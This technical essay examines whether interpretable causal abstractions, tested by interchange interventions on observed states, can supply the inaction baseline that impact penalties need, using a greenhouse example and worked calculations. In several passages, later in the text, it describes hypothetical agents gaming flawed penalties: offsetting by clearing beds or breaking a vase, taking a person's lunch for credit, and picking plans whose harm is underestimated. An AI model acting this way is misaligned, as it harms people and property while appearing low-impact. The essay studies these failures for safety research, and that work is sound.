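# Whether causal abstractions tested on observed states can support impact estimates against an inaction baseline

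## Impact measures, world models and tests of interpretable abstractions

In AI safety research, an impact measure is a number for how much an agent changes the world. The agent is a program that chooses a sequence of actions and earns a reward for the results its designers want. Designers usually subtract the impact measure from that reward to discourage changes nobody asked for. This way, they don't have to list in advance everything the agent should leave alone, such as each vase or file.

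Impact measures compare the world as it is with the world as it would have been had the agent not acted. Nobody can observe the second world, so estimating impact requires predicting it. Outside toy problems, the obvious predictor is a neural network trained to predict how the environment changes. Checking its prediction requires a way to interpret the network, and the proposal at issue is to do this through a small causal model with named variables.

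### The penalty and its baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at step t as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁ ; s′ₜ₊₁)

where sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ the agent's action and r the reward for the task. The state s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline, meaning the state with which one compares the outcome of the action. The function d is the deviation, which turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number, and β sets how much impact costs relative to the task. With a sensible β, a robot crossing a room walks around a vase, because the second or two it would save by walking through it is worth less than the penalty. The same robot will still break eggs if someone orders an omelette, since the reward is large and no omelette leaves the eggs whole.

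Most of the argument in this literature is about the baseline. Suppose a household robot starts tidying a living room at 9:00. A window is open, the floor is dry, and a cup and an apple are on the table. The robot shuts the window at 9:20. At 9:30, rain starts blowing against that side of the house. The resident comes in and eats the apple. The robot picks up the cup at 10:00.

The starting-state baseline is the room as it was at nine. The inaction baseline is the room as it would be at ten if the robot had done nothing since nine. The stepwise inaction baseline is the room as it would be if the robot had skipped only its latest action, which was picking up the cup.

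| | Actual state at ten | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window | shut | open | open | shut |
| Floor | dry | dry | wet | dry |
| Apple | eaten | on the table | eaten | eaten |
| Cup | in the robot's hand | on the table | on the table | on the table |
| Differences from the actual state | | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The two scores of three have different causes. Under the starting-state baseline, the robot is penalized for the change in the apple, which it never touched. Under the inaction baseline, it is penalized for having kept the floor dry. Each baseline can give an agent odd incentives, such as undoing its own good work, and Krakovna and colleagues built their experiments around these incentives. For the present problem, the more important difference is that the robot observed the starting state at nine, but nobody observed the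 inaction state, in which the floor is wet.

"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent a null action that has the same effect as switching it off for one step. Their inaction baseline is the outcome if the agent takes that action at every step. Armstrong and Levinstein had earlier proposed using the world in which nobody ever turns the system on as the baseline.

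The stepwise baseline departs from the actual history by a single action, but comparing states right after that action misses delayed effects. If the agent has just put a vase on a conveyor belt, for example, the vase is still whole one step later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two rollouts, sequences of predicted states where each prediction is used to make the next. One rollout starts from the actual state and the other from the baseline state, and the agent stays idle in both. So a stepwise baseline that accounts for delayed effects also depends on a sequence of states in which the agent does nothing.

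Counting differences, as in the table, is a crude deviation. Krakovna and colleagues use reachability instead. They write R(x; y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y: with discounting, the value is 1 if it is already there, lower the more steps it needs, and 0 if it can never arrive. The simplest deviation built on this is unreachability, 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), which has the flaw that breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both score the maximum of 1. Their own relative reachability avoids that by averaging over all states s the loss

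max( R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 )

so that every further state the agent puts out of reach adds to the penalty. A related deviation, attainable utility, comes from Turner and colleagues. It takes a set of reward functions and averages the absolute change in how much of each reward the agent could still collect.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, also describe a version that works on features. One picks a long list of coarse facts about the world, φ₁ to φ_N (Armstrong and Levinstein's examples include the air pressure in Dhaka), and the deviation can then be the expected value of the largest gap:

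E[ maxᵢ | φᵢ(sₜ) − φᵢ(s′ₜ) | ]

This version fits most naturally with an interpretable causal model because the model's named variables can serve as the features. Whichever deviation measure one picks, the baseline state is one of its two arguments, so a mistake about that state directly affects the penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still summarises the side-effects literature as a baseline, often one with no action, plus a penalty for departing from it.

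### Predicting the state nobody observed

In their review, Naiff and Goel list a prediction model, a default world and a measure among the things an agent needs to judge its own impact. The early experiments could assume that a prediction model was available. Krakovna and colleagues worked in small gridworlds, board-like environments of a few squares, and used a perfect model of the environment to predict the results of the null action. They gave their reliance on this simulator as one reason why their exact method would not work in much larger environments.

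A robot in a real living room has no perfect simulator, and no one can rerun the morning with the robot idle. What it might have is a world model, a neural network trained to predict how an environment changes, given its state and the agent's action. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, put the definition in terms of probabilities. An action-conditioned world model gives a distribution

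p( zₜ₊₁, …, zₜ₊ₕ | hₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁ )

over the next h states z, given the history hₜ and a candidate sequence of actions. (Their full version also predicts rewards.) The word "candidate" matters. As *False Prophets* (2026) points out in a study of the security of such models, predicting the next state does not require anyone to carry out the action. One can therefore fill every slot in the sequence with the null action. Starting from the room at nine, the network predicts the room a moment later with the robot idle, then takes that prediction as its input and predicts the moment after, and so on until ten. The last state in the rollout is the inaction baseline.

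Engineers developed world models for planning and for training agents on simulated experience. In their survey, Wang and colleagues trace this work from early robots that predicted camera images to systems such as Dreamer, which learns how to act from rollouts in a compact internal state. They warn that a model can predict a plausible future and still get the effect of an action wrong, and they call a model "controllable" only if it predicts how interventions change outcomes. An inaction baseline requires a model that can do this for one specific action, doing nothing, which may be rare in the data.

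The answer can also be hard to read, because in many world models the states z are lists of a few hundred unlabeled numbers, with nothing to show which of them describe the floor. Some results suggest that the information can be recovered. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) reports experiments on two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Simple linear readouts recovered the state of the game almost as well as more flexible ones, and interventions on the internal representations shifted the models' predictions accordingly, with correlations above 0.95. Finding a variable in a network still leaves much unknown about how the network uses it to compute what comes next, which researchers study with causal models.

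### Causal models and what makes one an abstraction

A structural causal model consists of variables, a set of possible values for each variable, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables. The living room example has three variables. Rain and Window are set from outside the model, and Floor has the mechanism "wet if it rains and the window is open, otherwise dry". An intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. If we set Window to open, regardless of what the robot did to it, and leave the other mechanisms unchanged, we can compute whether the floor would have been wet.

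*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives these definitions in general form and also treats a neural network as a causal model. Each neuron is a variable, and its mechanism is the weights and activation function that produce its value. In that sense people already know every causal fact about a network, but they cannot follow it at that level of detail, so they want a smaller causal model that is true of the same system.

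An abstraction, then, is a small causal model with named variables together with a map from the network's internal states to those variables. The map assigns a group of neurons to each named variable, says which patterns of activity in the group correspond to which values, and ignores the neurons left over. What makes the small model faithful is a condition on interventions. Let L be the network and H the small model, let τ translate states of L into states of H, and let ω translate interventions on L into interventions on H. Then for every intervention I that ω covers,

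τ( L after I ) = H after ω(I)

On the left, we overwrite the neurons that represent the window, run the network to the end, and translate the result into a value for the floor. On the right, we first translate the overwritten neurons into a setting of Window, then apply that setting in the small model and compute the floor there. The abstraction holds if both procedures give the same result. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) states the same requirement for probabilistic models, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) still uses it.

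### A swap, worked through

A network has too many possible internal states for anyone to check the condition on all of them. The usual test is the interchange intervention, which runs a network on one input while replacing part of its internal state with the value that part takes on another input. Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate it in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022) with a network small enough to work through by hand.

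It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and it should output true only when both are true. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.45·x₁ + 0.05·x₂
h₂ = 0.05·x₁ + 0.5·x₂

The output is true if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero. This total is 0.05 when both inputs are true and −0.5, −0.45 or −1 otherwise, so the network is right for all four input pairs. The proposed abstraction has a variable V₁ that copies the first input, a variable V₂ that copies the second, and an output that is true when both V₁ and V₂ are true. It aligns V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂.

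The inputs in the paper are true-or-false values with no further meaning, but one can read them as "it rains" and "the window is open", and the output as "the floor gets wet". A single swap on V₁ then works as follows.

1. Choose a base input, say a dry day with the window open (x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1). Here h₁ is 0.05 and h₂ is 0.5.
2. Choose a source input, say a rainy day with the window shut (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0). Here h₁ is 0.45.
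3. Run the network on the base again, but overwrite h₁ with the 0.45 from the source. The total is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so the output is false and the floor stays dry.
4. Make the same swap in the abstraction. V₁ takes its value from the source (rain) and V₂ keeps its value from the base (open window), so the output is true and the floor gets wet.

The network gives the correct output when it receives rain and an open window as an ordinary input, but not when a swap produces the same situation. This happens because h₁ carries a little information about the window as well as the rain, so the swap also brings in the wrong information about the window.

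To turn such comparisons into a score, researchers use interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, the share of sampled interchange interventions on which the network and the abstraction give the same output. For one variable and a set X of inputs,

IIA = (1/|X|²) · Σ 1{ H(b, s) = κ(N(b, s)) }

where the sum runs over all pairs of a base b and a source s in X. N(b, s) is the network's output after the swap, H(b, s) is the abstraction's, κ translates the network's output into the abstraction's terms (above zero becomes "true"), and the term in braces counts 1 when the two agree and 0 when they don't. The small network has 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs for each of its two variables, 32 swaps in all. Six of them disagree, which leaves 26 out of 32, or 81.25%. (In four of the six the total is exactly zero, which the count treats as false.)

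All six errors behind the 81.25% accuracy occur in the eight swaps where the abstraction outputs true, meaning a wet floor. The network is correct in the other 24, where the abstraction outputs false. In the two wet-floor swaps it gets right, the base and source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing. The network therefore fails every swap between different inputs that should produce a wet floor.

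The abstraction's score thus depends on which swaps one counts. The definition of IIA in *Causal Abstraction* makes this explicit by replacing the plain average over pairs with an expected value under a probability distribution the researcher chooses. The same network and abstraction score 81.25% if that distribution covers all 32 swaps evenly, but 25% if it evenly covers only the eight whose output should be true.

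Geiger and colleagues use the example to introduce a training method. They take the failed swap above, use the abstraction's answer as the correct label, and adjust the weights once. Afterwards the network still gives the right answer on all four inputs, and its IIA is 100%. The original and adjusted networks therefore give the same answers on ordinary inputs, but only the adjusted one computes the conjunction in the way the abstraction describes. The main reason to test with interventions is that correct answers on ordinary inputs don't show how a network computes them.

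*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses distributed alignment search to find variables that span many neurons. The method uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of the hidden vector such that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates, and then rotating back, has the effect the causal model predicts. The paper demonstrates this on another conjunction network, whose weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. Swaps of single neurons fail on this network, but swaps made after undoing this rotation in the hidden vector always succeed.

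### From swaps to a world without the agent's action

Networks of realistic size have too many pairs of inputs to test them all, so researchers test a sample. A high score supports the abstraction on those pairs, but *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating causal variables in networks, notes that such a score does not by itself establish an exact abstraction. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) uses the term "interchange abstraction" for the weaker property, where one can check the condition only on states that arise from the network itself.

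Work on world models has begun to use related interventions. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a network with 192 internal numbers to predict two discs moving and colliding in a box. They then changed its internal state once, along only four directions, to alter one disc's velocity, and let the network run unaided for twelve steps. For modest changes, the rollout followed the altered course closely enough to pass their preregistered criteria. The method is related to the interchange intervention, but it computes the edit from a formula fitted to training examples instead of swapping in values from a second input. It starts a counterfactual rollout from inside a world model, which is close to what an inaction baseline requires. Liu and Chen are also unusually explicit about scope, limiting their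 result to the starting states, the kinds and sizes of edit, and the edit times they tested.

In their follow-up paper, *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) tracked the edit as the network kept running. After one step, only 0.8 to 13.7% of the edit (by squared size) remained in the four directions where they had made it, although it still affected the prediction. If other world models behave the same way, a map fitted to internal states at one step could misread the same variable a few steps later. This would be a problem for impact estimates, because an inaction baseline may lie hundreds of steps into a rollout.

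Swaps are also restricted to values that some input has produced, although they can combine those values in new ways. In the conjunction network, for example, a swap can produce h₁ = 0.45 together with h₂ = 0.5, which no input does. Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that the map, when built from inputs in the usual way, is defined only for internal values that occur on some input to the network. An abstraction's tested region is the set of states and interventions that the tests could have sampled.

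In practice, the inputs for such tests come from available data, and data from a working robot show rooms in which the robot has been at work. The inaction baseline is a room in which it has done nothing for an hour. The network's prediction for that room may disagree with the real environment, which is world-model error. Even if the network is right, the small causal model may misdescribe what it predicts, which is abstraction error. An IIA measured on observed inputs bears only on abstraction error, and only inside the tested region. It therefore does not settle whether the causal model can support a penalty that depends on a baseline state that may lie outside that region.

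## How an error at the baseline changes an impact estimate

A wrong baseline can reverse an impact penalty's ranking of two plans. The greenhouse example below is invented.

### A greenhouse with a backup heater

An agent runs the heating in a greenhouse of 100 plants and keeps the temperature between 15 and 25 °C, so all the data come from that range. Engineers train a world model on the data and fit an abstraction to the model. In the abstraction, an unheated greenhouse cools by 1 °C an hour, and plants die below 5 °C. The data support the cooling rule, since the heating often switches off for an hour or two and the temperature then falls at that rate. No plant in the data got cold enough to die, so the 5 °C threshold is an extrapolation, but suppose it is correct. Suppose also that the world model and the abstraction agree on every interchange intervention that uses states from the data,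 so the IIA is 100%.

The data contain no trace of the keeper next door, who starts a backup heater if the greenhouse ever cools to 10 °C.

The table follows the inaction baseline for 20 hours from a start at 20 °C.

| Hours of inaction | Temperature in the abstraction | Real temperature | Live plants in the abstraction | Real live plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 °C | 20 °C | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 15 °C | 15 °C | 100 | 100 |
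| 10 | 10 °C | 10 °C | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 5 °C | 10 °C | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 0 °C | 10 °C | 0 | 100 |

The rollout leaves the range of the data after five hours, but the predicted temperature stays correct until hour ten and the predicted number of plants until hour fifteen. So leaving that range doesn't by itself make the estimate wrong, and someone who checked the abstraction by switching the agent off for eight hours would find no error.

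Plan X clears the beds, which leaves no live plants. Plan Y heats the greenhouse as usual, which leaves all 100 alive. A plan's deviation is the absolute difference between the number of live plants after the plan and the number in the baseline.

| | Live plants after the plan | Estimated deviation (baseline 0) | True deviation (baseline 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X: clear the beds | 0 | 0 | 100 |
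| Plan Y: heat as usual | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The penalty therefore favours the plan that destroys everything. If heating earns g more reward than clearing the beds, the agent still clears them whenever g is less than 100β, where β is the weight on the penalty. A larger β makes the agent clear the beds over a wider range of g. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the common practice of starting with a high weight as a precaution and lowering it until the agent does its job. In the greenhouse, a high starting weight can lead the agent to destroy the plants.

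Some of the trouble here could come from the inaction baseline itself. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is a poor standard for any task that needs continuous control, such as driving a car on a highway. Heating a greenhouse is such a task. Without the keeper, the plants really would die if the agent did nothing, and a perfectly accurate penalty would still favour clearing the beds. With the keeper, the inaction baseline is a sensible standard, and the whole problem comes from predicting it wrongly. (A stepwise baseline would stay closer to the data.)

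### Why the error does not cancel

Every plan is compared with the same inaction baseline, so the baseline count is 100 plants too low for every plan. Whether this error cancels when the agent compares plans depends on the deviation measure. Let B be the number of live plants in the baseline and A the number after the plan.

| Deviation | True, plan X | True, plan Y | Estimated, plan X | Estimated, plan Y |
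|---|---|---|---|---|
| B − A | 100 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| absolute value of B − A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B − A if positive, otherwise 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the deviation is the plain difference B − A, an error in the baseline cancels when two plans are compared. Plan X scores 100 more than plan Y with either the true baseline or the false one. But any other baseline would give the same gap, so the baseline would serve no purpose. The baseline affects the agent's choice only if the deviation treats increases and decreases differently from a plain subtraction, and then errors in the baseline also affect the choice.

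Krakovna and colleagues tested both the absolute and the truncated form (the last row) in their gridworlds. In the greenhouse, the absolute form makes the agent prefer clearing the beds. The truncated form, which counts only losses, no longer penalizes heating, but it doesn't penalize killing 100 plants either, so the penalty is the same for both plans.

A later method replaces the penalty with a reward for keeping future tasks possible. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, the baseline serves as a filter, so that the agent gets no credit for tasks that would have become impossible anyway. In a deterministic environment, the credit for a task is

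min( γⁿ, γᵐ )

where n is the number of steps the task takes from the agent's actual state, m the number it takes from the baseline state, and γ a discount factor below 1. If the task is impossible from one of the two states, the credit is 0. Suppose the future task is to pick a tomato. With a predicted baseline in which every plant is dead, the credit is 0 whether the agent has kept the plants alive or not, so nothing discourages it from clearing the beds.

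The opposite mistake can give the agent a reason to interfere with other people. "Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" proves that in deterministic environments, an agent rewarded only for future tasks can't do better than follow the baseline policy, so it has no reason to interfere. But the proof takes the baseline state from the environment's real dynamics. If a model wrongly predicts that someone's lunch would stay on the table, the filter lets through future tasks that involve the lunch, and the agent can earn credit by taking it before its owner eats it.

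In the greenhouse, the mistake does cancel under every deviation for one plan, which is doing nothing. The abstraction predicts no live plants either after the plan or in the baseline, so the estimated deviation is 0, which is correct. The mistake may also cancel for plans that closely resemble inaction.

### A bound on the error

Let A now be the whole state after a plan and B the true baseline state, and let Â and B̂ be the predictions of them. Suppose that d is a distance, which means among other things that it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality: going from one state to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Then

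d(Â, B̂) ≤ d(Â, A) + d(A, B) + d(B, B̂)

Subtracting the true deviation d(A, B) from both sides limits how far the estimate can be too high. The same steps with the true and predicted states exchanged limit how far it can be too low. Together they give

| d(Â, B̂) − d(A, B) | ≤ d(Â, A) + d(B̂, B)

The error in the estimate is at most the error in the predicted outcome plus the error in the predicted baseline. For plans X and Y, the predicted outcome is right and the baseline is off by 100, so the bound is 100, and the actual error is also 100. For doing nothing, the outcome is the baseline, so both predictions are off by the same 100. The bound is therefore 200, but the actual error is 0 because the two errors cancel.

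The second term splits again. Write W for the baseline that the world model predicts, translated into the abstraction's variables. Another use of the triangle inequality gives

d(B̂, B) ≤ d(B̂, W) + d(W, B)

where d(B̂, W) is the abstraction error and d(W, B) the world-model error. The greenhouse can go wrong through either. A network that has only ever learned from this greenhouse has no way of knowing about the keeper. It would predict dead plants, and the abstraction would describe that prediction faithfully. The abstraction error is then 0 and the world-model error 100, and even a test of the abstraction on the freezing greenhouse would come out perfect. But suppose engineers had first trained the network on many other greenhouses with keepers, and it correctly predicts that the plants survive. Now the world-model error is 0, the abstraction error is 100, and the same test would expose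 it.

The bound also holds for the truncated deviation, which isn't symmetric and so isn't a distance, if one measures the errors on the right-hand side as absolute differences. The bound can fail for other measures. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, simplify a model of two air conditioners in two steps, each of which deletes the influence of one machine on the room temperature. They compare the models' predictions with both machines at their highest setting, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for the two together. The chance of a temperature above the lowest value on the scale is 39% in the original model and 0.01% in the final one. They prove that under the Jensen–Shannon distance,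 which obeys the triangle inequality, the total error of successive simplifications is at most the sum of their individual errors.

They also argue, less formally, that this extends to reality, so a simplified model's distance from the real system is at most the detailed model's distance plus the error of the simplification. Measuring the detailed model's distance would require performing each intervention on the real system and seeing how easily someone could tell the results from the model's. For the greenhouse, that would mean turning off the agent's heating for 20 hours.

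An engineer may know the world model's error in degrees, but the penalty is measured in plants. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) shows that an error of α in a detailed model can become an error of kα in an abstraction of it, where k is the largest factor by which translating into the coarser variables multiplies a difference. Thresholds make k large. If the network predicts a low of 4.9 °C and the real low is 5.1 °C, it is off by 0.2 °C but wrong about all 100 plants, so k is at least 500 plants per degree.

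IIA helps estimate only one of these terms, the abstraction error within the tested region. It is also an average over many states, while the bound depends on the error at one particular state. Beckers and colleagues instead define the error of an abstraction as the worst case over a set of allowed interventions, and *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) defines it relative to a chosen set of environments and interventions. Either definition would cover the baseline if the chosen set included 20 hours of inaction.

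More testing on the same data wouldn't help. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built small transformers that rank the numbers in a list, and tested a false explanation of them that failed only when the first number was the smallest, which happens one time in ℓ for a list of ℓ numbers. Catching the error with 95% reliability took about 2.5ℓ sampled interventions, or around 38 for a list of 15. In general, it takes on the order of 1/p tests to expose an explanation that is wrong on a fraction p of inputs. In the greenhouse data p is zero, because the keeper never acts between 15 and 25 °C.

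Méloux and colleagues also point out that IIA compares only outputs, so an abstraction can score 100% and still misdescribe intermediate variables. An impact measure might well use those variables as features.

### Kinds of failure

The impact estimate understates harm when the predicted baseline is closer to the harmful outcome than the true baseline is. This happens with plan X. The agent receives little or no penalty for the damage because the predicted baseline already includes it.

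An error in the baseline can also penalise harmless acts, as with plan Y. An agent penalised too heavily for acting may simply do less, which would make this the safer error, but it can also lower its penalty by moving the world towards the false baseline. Krakovna and colleagues observed a related behaviour, which they call offsetting, in an environment where an agent was rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. The agent earned the reward, then put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have done without the agent. In the greenhouse, an agent could heat the plants all day, collect the reward for that, and clear the beds in the evening to match a baseline state that was never going to occur.

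The third failure is a variable missing from the abstraction. Here the keeper is missing, and omitting a cause leads to a wrong value for a variable the abstraction does have. Comparing the network with the abstraction can't reveal the omission if the network also lacks the keeper, but if the network represents the keeper in neurons the abstraction ignores, testing those neurons might. Méloux and colleagues propose such a test, which overwrites the ignored parts of a system with noise and counts any change in the output as an error. In six controlled cases, each with a different flaw, their metric detected all six flaws and IIA detected two. The noise might activate the keeper's neurons even at 20 °C, if it happened to resemble the activity a cold greenhouse would cause.

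The missing variable can also be the one the agent harms. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a baseline in which the plant stands idle. This baseline is easy to predict, since an idle plant releases nothing. But the penalty doesn't distinguish oxygen from poison, so the agent may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. The error bound doesn't cover this harm because it includes only differences in the variables that d measures, so every term in it can be zero even if the agent poisons a river.

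### Why an agent would tend to choose underestimated plans

So far the plans were given, and the errors for X and Y were equal in size and opposite in direction. But an agent that searches for plans with a low estimated penalty will tend to find those whose impact is underestimated. This argument is theoretical, and the greenhouse example illustrates it.

An agent might choose among 101 plans that leave 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100 plants alive. For a plan that leaves a plants alive, the estimated deviation is a and the true deviation is 100 − a, so the error is 2a − 100. The average error is zero, so someone who checked the estimates on randomly chosen plans would find no bias. But if the plans earn equal reward, the agent picks the one with the lowest estimate. That plan leaves no plants alive (a = 0), and its estimate is 100 too low, the largest underestimate among the plans.

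Less regular errors can cause the same problem. Suppose two plans each have a true deviation of 50, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, independently of the other. The agent takes the plan with the lower estimate, and that estimate averages 45. With ten such plans, the lowest estimate averages about 40, though the chosen plan's true deviation is still 50. Rewards make the problem more serious when the highest-reward plans are also damaging, because a correct penalty would have ruled out those plans and an underestimated one lets the agent choose them.

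If no estimate is off by more than e and the plans earn equal reward, the true deviation of the chosen plan exceeds that of the best plan by at most 2e. For example, if the estimates are off by at most 5 plants, the difference is at most 10 plants. In the greenhouse, e is 100, so the bound is 200 plants, which is too loose to be useful.

The closest evidence comes from planning with world models, where an agent searches for actions with a low predicted cost. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran a planner that samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones around them, and repeats this 30 times. They executed the current plan after every round. On a task that required getting through a door in a wall, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling.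 Whenever a final plan failed but an earlier one had worked, the final plan had the lower predicted cost. The futures predicted for these failing plans also looked normal, and none of the scores they tried reliably identified the plans.

The size of the effect varies a lot. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, but in the other six it failed on no more than 8%. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) looked for the effect in a method that combines sampling with a gradient-based optimiser, which one might expect to be better at finding a model's errors. All its planners overestimated their returns by similar amounts, the combined method no more than sampling alone. Some of that overestimation was to be expected anyway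 from the way the researchers had trained the estimate of future returns.

Training on broader data seems to reduce the bias without removing it. In *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026), a small model learned from 206 demonstrations to push a block onto a target, then scored actions that the demonstrators had not chosen. When it picked the best of 256 candidate plans, it underestimated the plan's cost by 5.9 units on average. Adding simulated outcomes of other actions to the training data cut this error to 2.3. Even with the added data, the model predicted 10.9 pixels of progress from the plans it selected in actual use, but they achieved 1.2.

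None of these experiments used an impact penalty. The closest experiment that did is in Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, which used a learned value function to estimate changes in attainable utility for a single extra reward. The penalty worked fairly well. On one task, the agent caused 39% of the side effects caused by an agent without the penalty. Side effects tended to increase when the extra reward was more complex, which the researchers attributed to a poorly learned value function. This is consistent with the worry that errors in a learned penalty do harm, but the researchers did not vary the error at the baseline or measure whether the agent favoured actions whose impact the penalty understated.

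Planning errors come to light when the agent acts. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a robot arm's world model predicted that the cube would stick to the gripper even when the grasp had missed. The researchers ran the planner, collected its failures and trained the model on them, which raised the success rate on the hardest tasks from 83.4% to 88.6% for one model and from 66.6% to 84.8% for another. Ordinary use does not correct an error at the inaction baseline in this way. If the agent clears the beds, it finds an empty greenhouse, as predicted, and the keeper still has no reason to light the heater.

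## The case that an abstraction is valid only where it was tested

One response to the greenhouse example is that an abstraction is valid only within its tested region. A perfect score between 15 and 25 °C then supports the cooling rule in that range but not at 5 °C. People who take this view think a test score is no reason to trust a baseline the tests could not have sampled, but they needn't think abstractions usually fail outside the tested region. The parts of the argument come from interpretability work that does not discuss impact measures.

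### What the definitions cover

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask what it takes for a physical system to carry out a given computation. They use two notions of abstraction. An exact transformation is any pair of maps, one for states and one for interventions, that satisfies the consistency condition for every intervention the second map covers. It may cover interventions that overwrite neurons with values no input produces. A constructive abstraction is a special case in which each named variable has its own group of neurons. It covers only interventions limited to what happens in the network when it runs on its inputs.

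Interchange interventions insert only values that some input has produced, so a researcher can run any number of these interventions without reaching a state for which the abstraction is undefined.

An example from the same paper shows how much this leaves open. A small network takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and checks whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two answers agree. For the first pair it uses two neurons:

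h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The abstraction has a variable for "the first two inputs are equal", and its map makes that variable true when neurons h₁ and h₂ have equal values. This rule is right for (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the only values the inputs can produce, but so is a rule that makes the variable true when h₁ + h₂ = 0. The two rules give different results for (1, 1), where the paper's rule would be wrong. The later layers use only the sum of the two neurons, so if someone overwrites both with 1, the network behaves as if the first two inputs were different. No swap would reveal this error, because a swap for that variable replaces both neurons together with values from a single input. The abstraction is still correct as defined, because the definition doesn't cover (1, 1).

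Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, generalize this point to activation patching, as many researchers call such swaps. Two candidate mechanisms that agree at every state an experiment reaches fit its results equally well, however much they differ elsewhere. Kadu and colleagues call the set of differences an experiment cannot detect the experiment's blind space, and researchers can calculate its size before reading any outputs.

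Suppose the candidates are all polynomials up to degree three in the outputs of two components, where one component feeds the other through a linear connection. Such a polynomial has 10 coefficients. Patching one component at a time moves the network's state along one of two lines, which cross at the unpatched state. A cubic on a line has four coefficients, and the lines share a point, so the experiment can determine at most 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 numbers. It leaves the other three of the ten dimensions, or 30%, undetermined. With five components, the polynomial has 56 coefficients and the experiment determines 16 numbers, which leaves 71.4% of the dimensions undetermined.

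In 185 runs on three language models, Kadu and colleagues found that patching one component at a time constrained every difference between cubic candidates at least weakly. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction they predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both components at once.

In the greenhouse, the range from 15 to 25 °C corresponds to the two lines. The keeper's heater adds a term to the cooling rule, and that term lies in the blind space because it is zero throughout that range.

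### Right for one question, wrong for another

An abstraction can also be correct for one query and wrong for another, where a query is a particular quantity computed from the causal model. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) defines correctness relative to a query for abstractions that merge detailed values with different effects. For example, a nutritionist might add two kinds of cholesterol together although one raises the rate of heart disease and the other lowers it.

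Their main example is about health insurance. Two cheap plans and one expensive plan are on offer. Claims succeed 90% of the time under one cheap plan and 10% of the time under the other. An analyst merges the two into a single value, "cheap". At the first company, four out of five cheap plans are the good one, so the success rate for "cheap" is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

At the second company the proportions are reversed and the rate is 0.26. An analyst who learned the effect of "cheap" from the first company's customers would be off by 48 percentage points at the second, even though both plans work the same way at both companies.

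Xia and Bareinboim solve this by treating an intervention on the merged variable as a mixture of detailed interventions, weighted by how often each one occurs in the given circumstances. They prove that a model built this way correctly answers every query expressible in the merged variables. Building it requires the complete detailed model, including the probabilities of its inputs. Those probabilities are a problem for an inaction baseline, because the data show how often things happen when the agent is acting. Suppose the variable Window in the living-room example counts both a window on the latch and a window thrown wide open as "open". The robot always leaves windows on the latch, and the resident usually throws them wide. An abstraction built from data on a room run by the robot would then predict little harm from rain through an open window, so the inaction baseline would include too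 little rain damage. This can happen even if every window position appears in the data.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* builds this dependence into its general definition of an abstraction, which includes a set of queries on which the two models must agree. A high IIA shows that they mostly agree on queries about swaps between observed inputs. An impact measure requires them to agree on a different query, such as how many plants are alive after 20 hours in which the agent does nothing.

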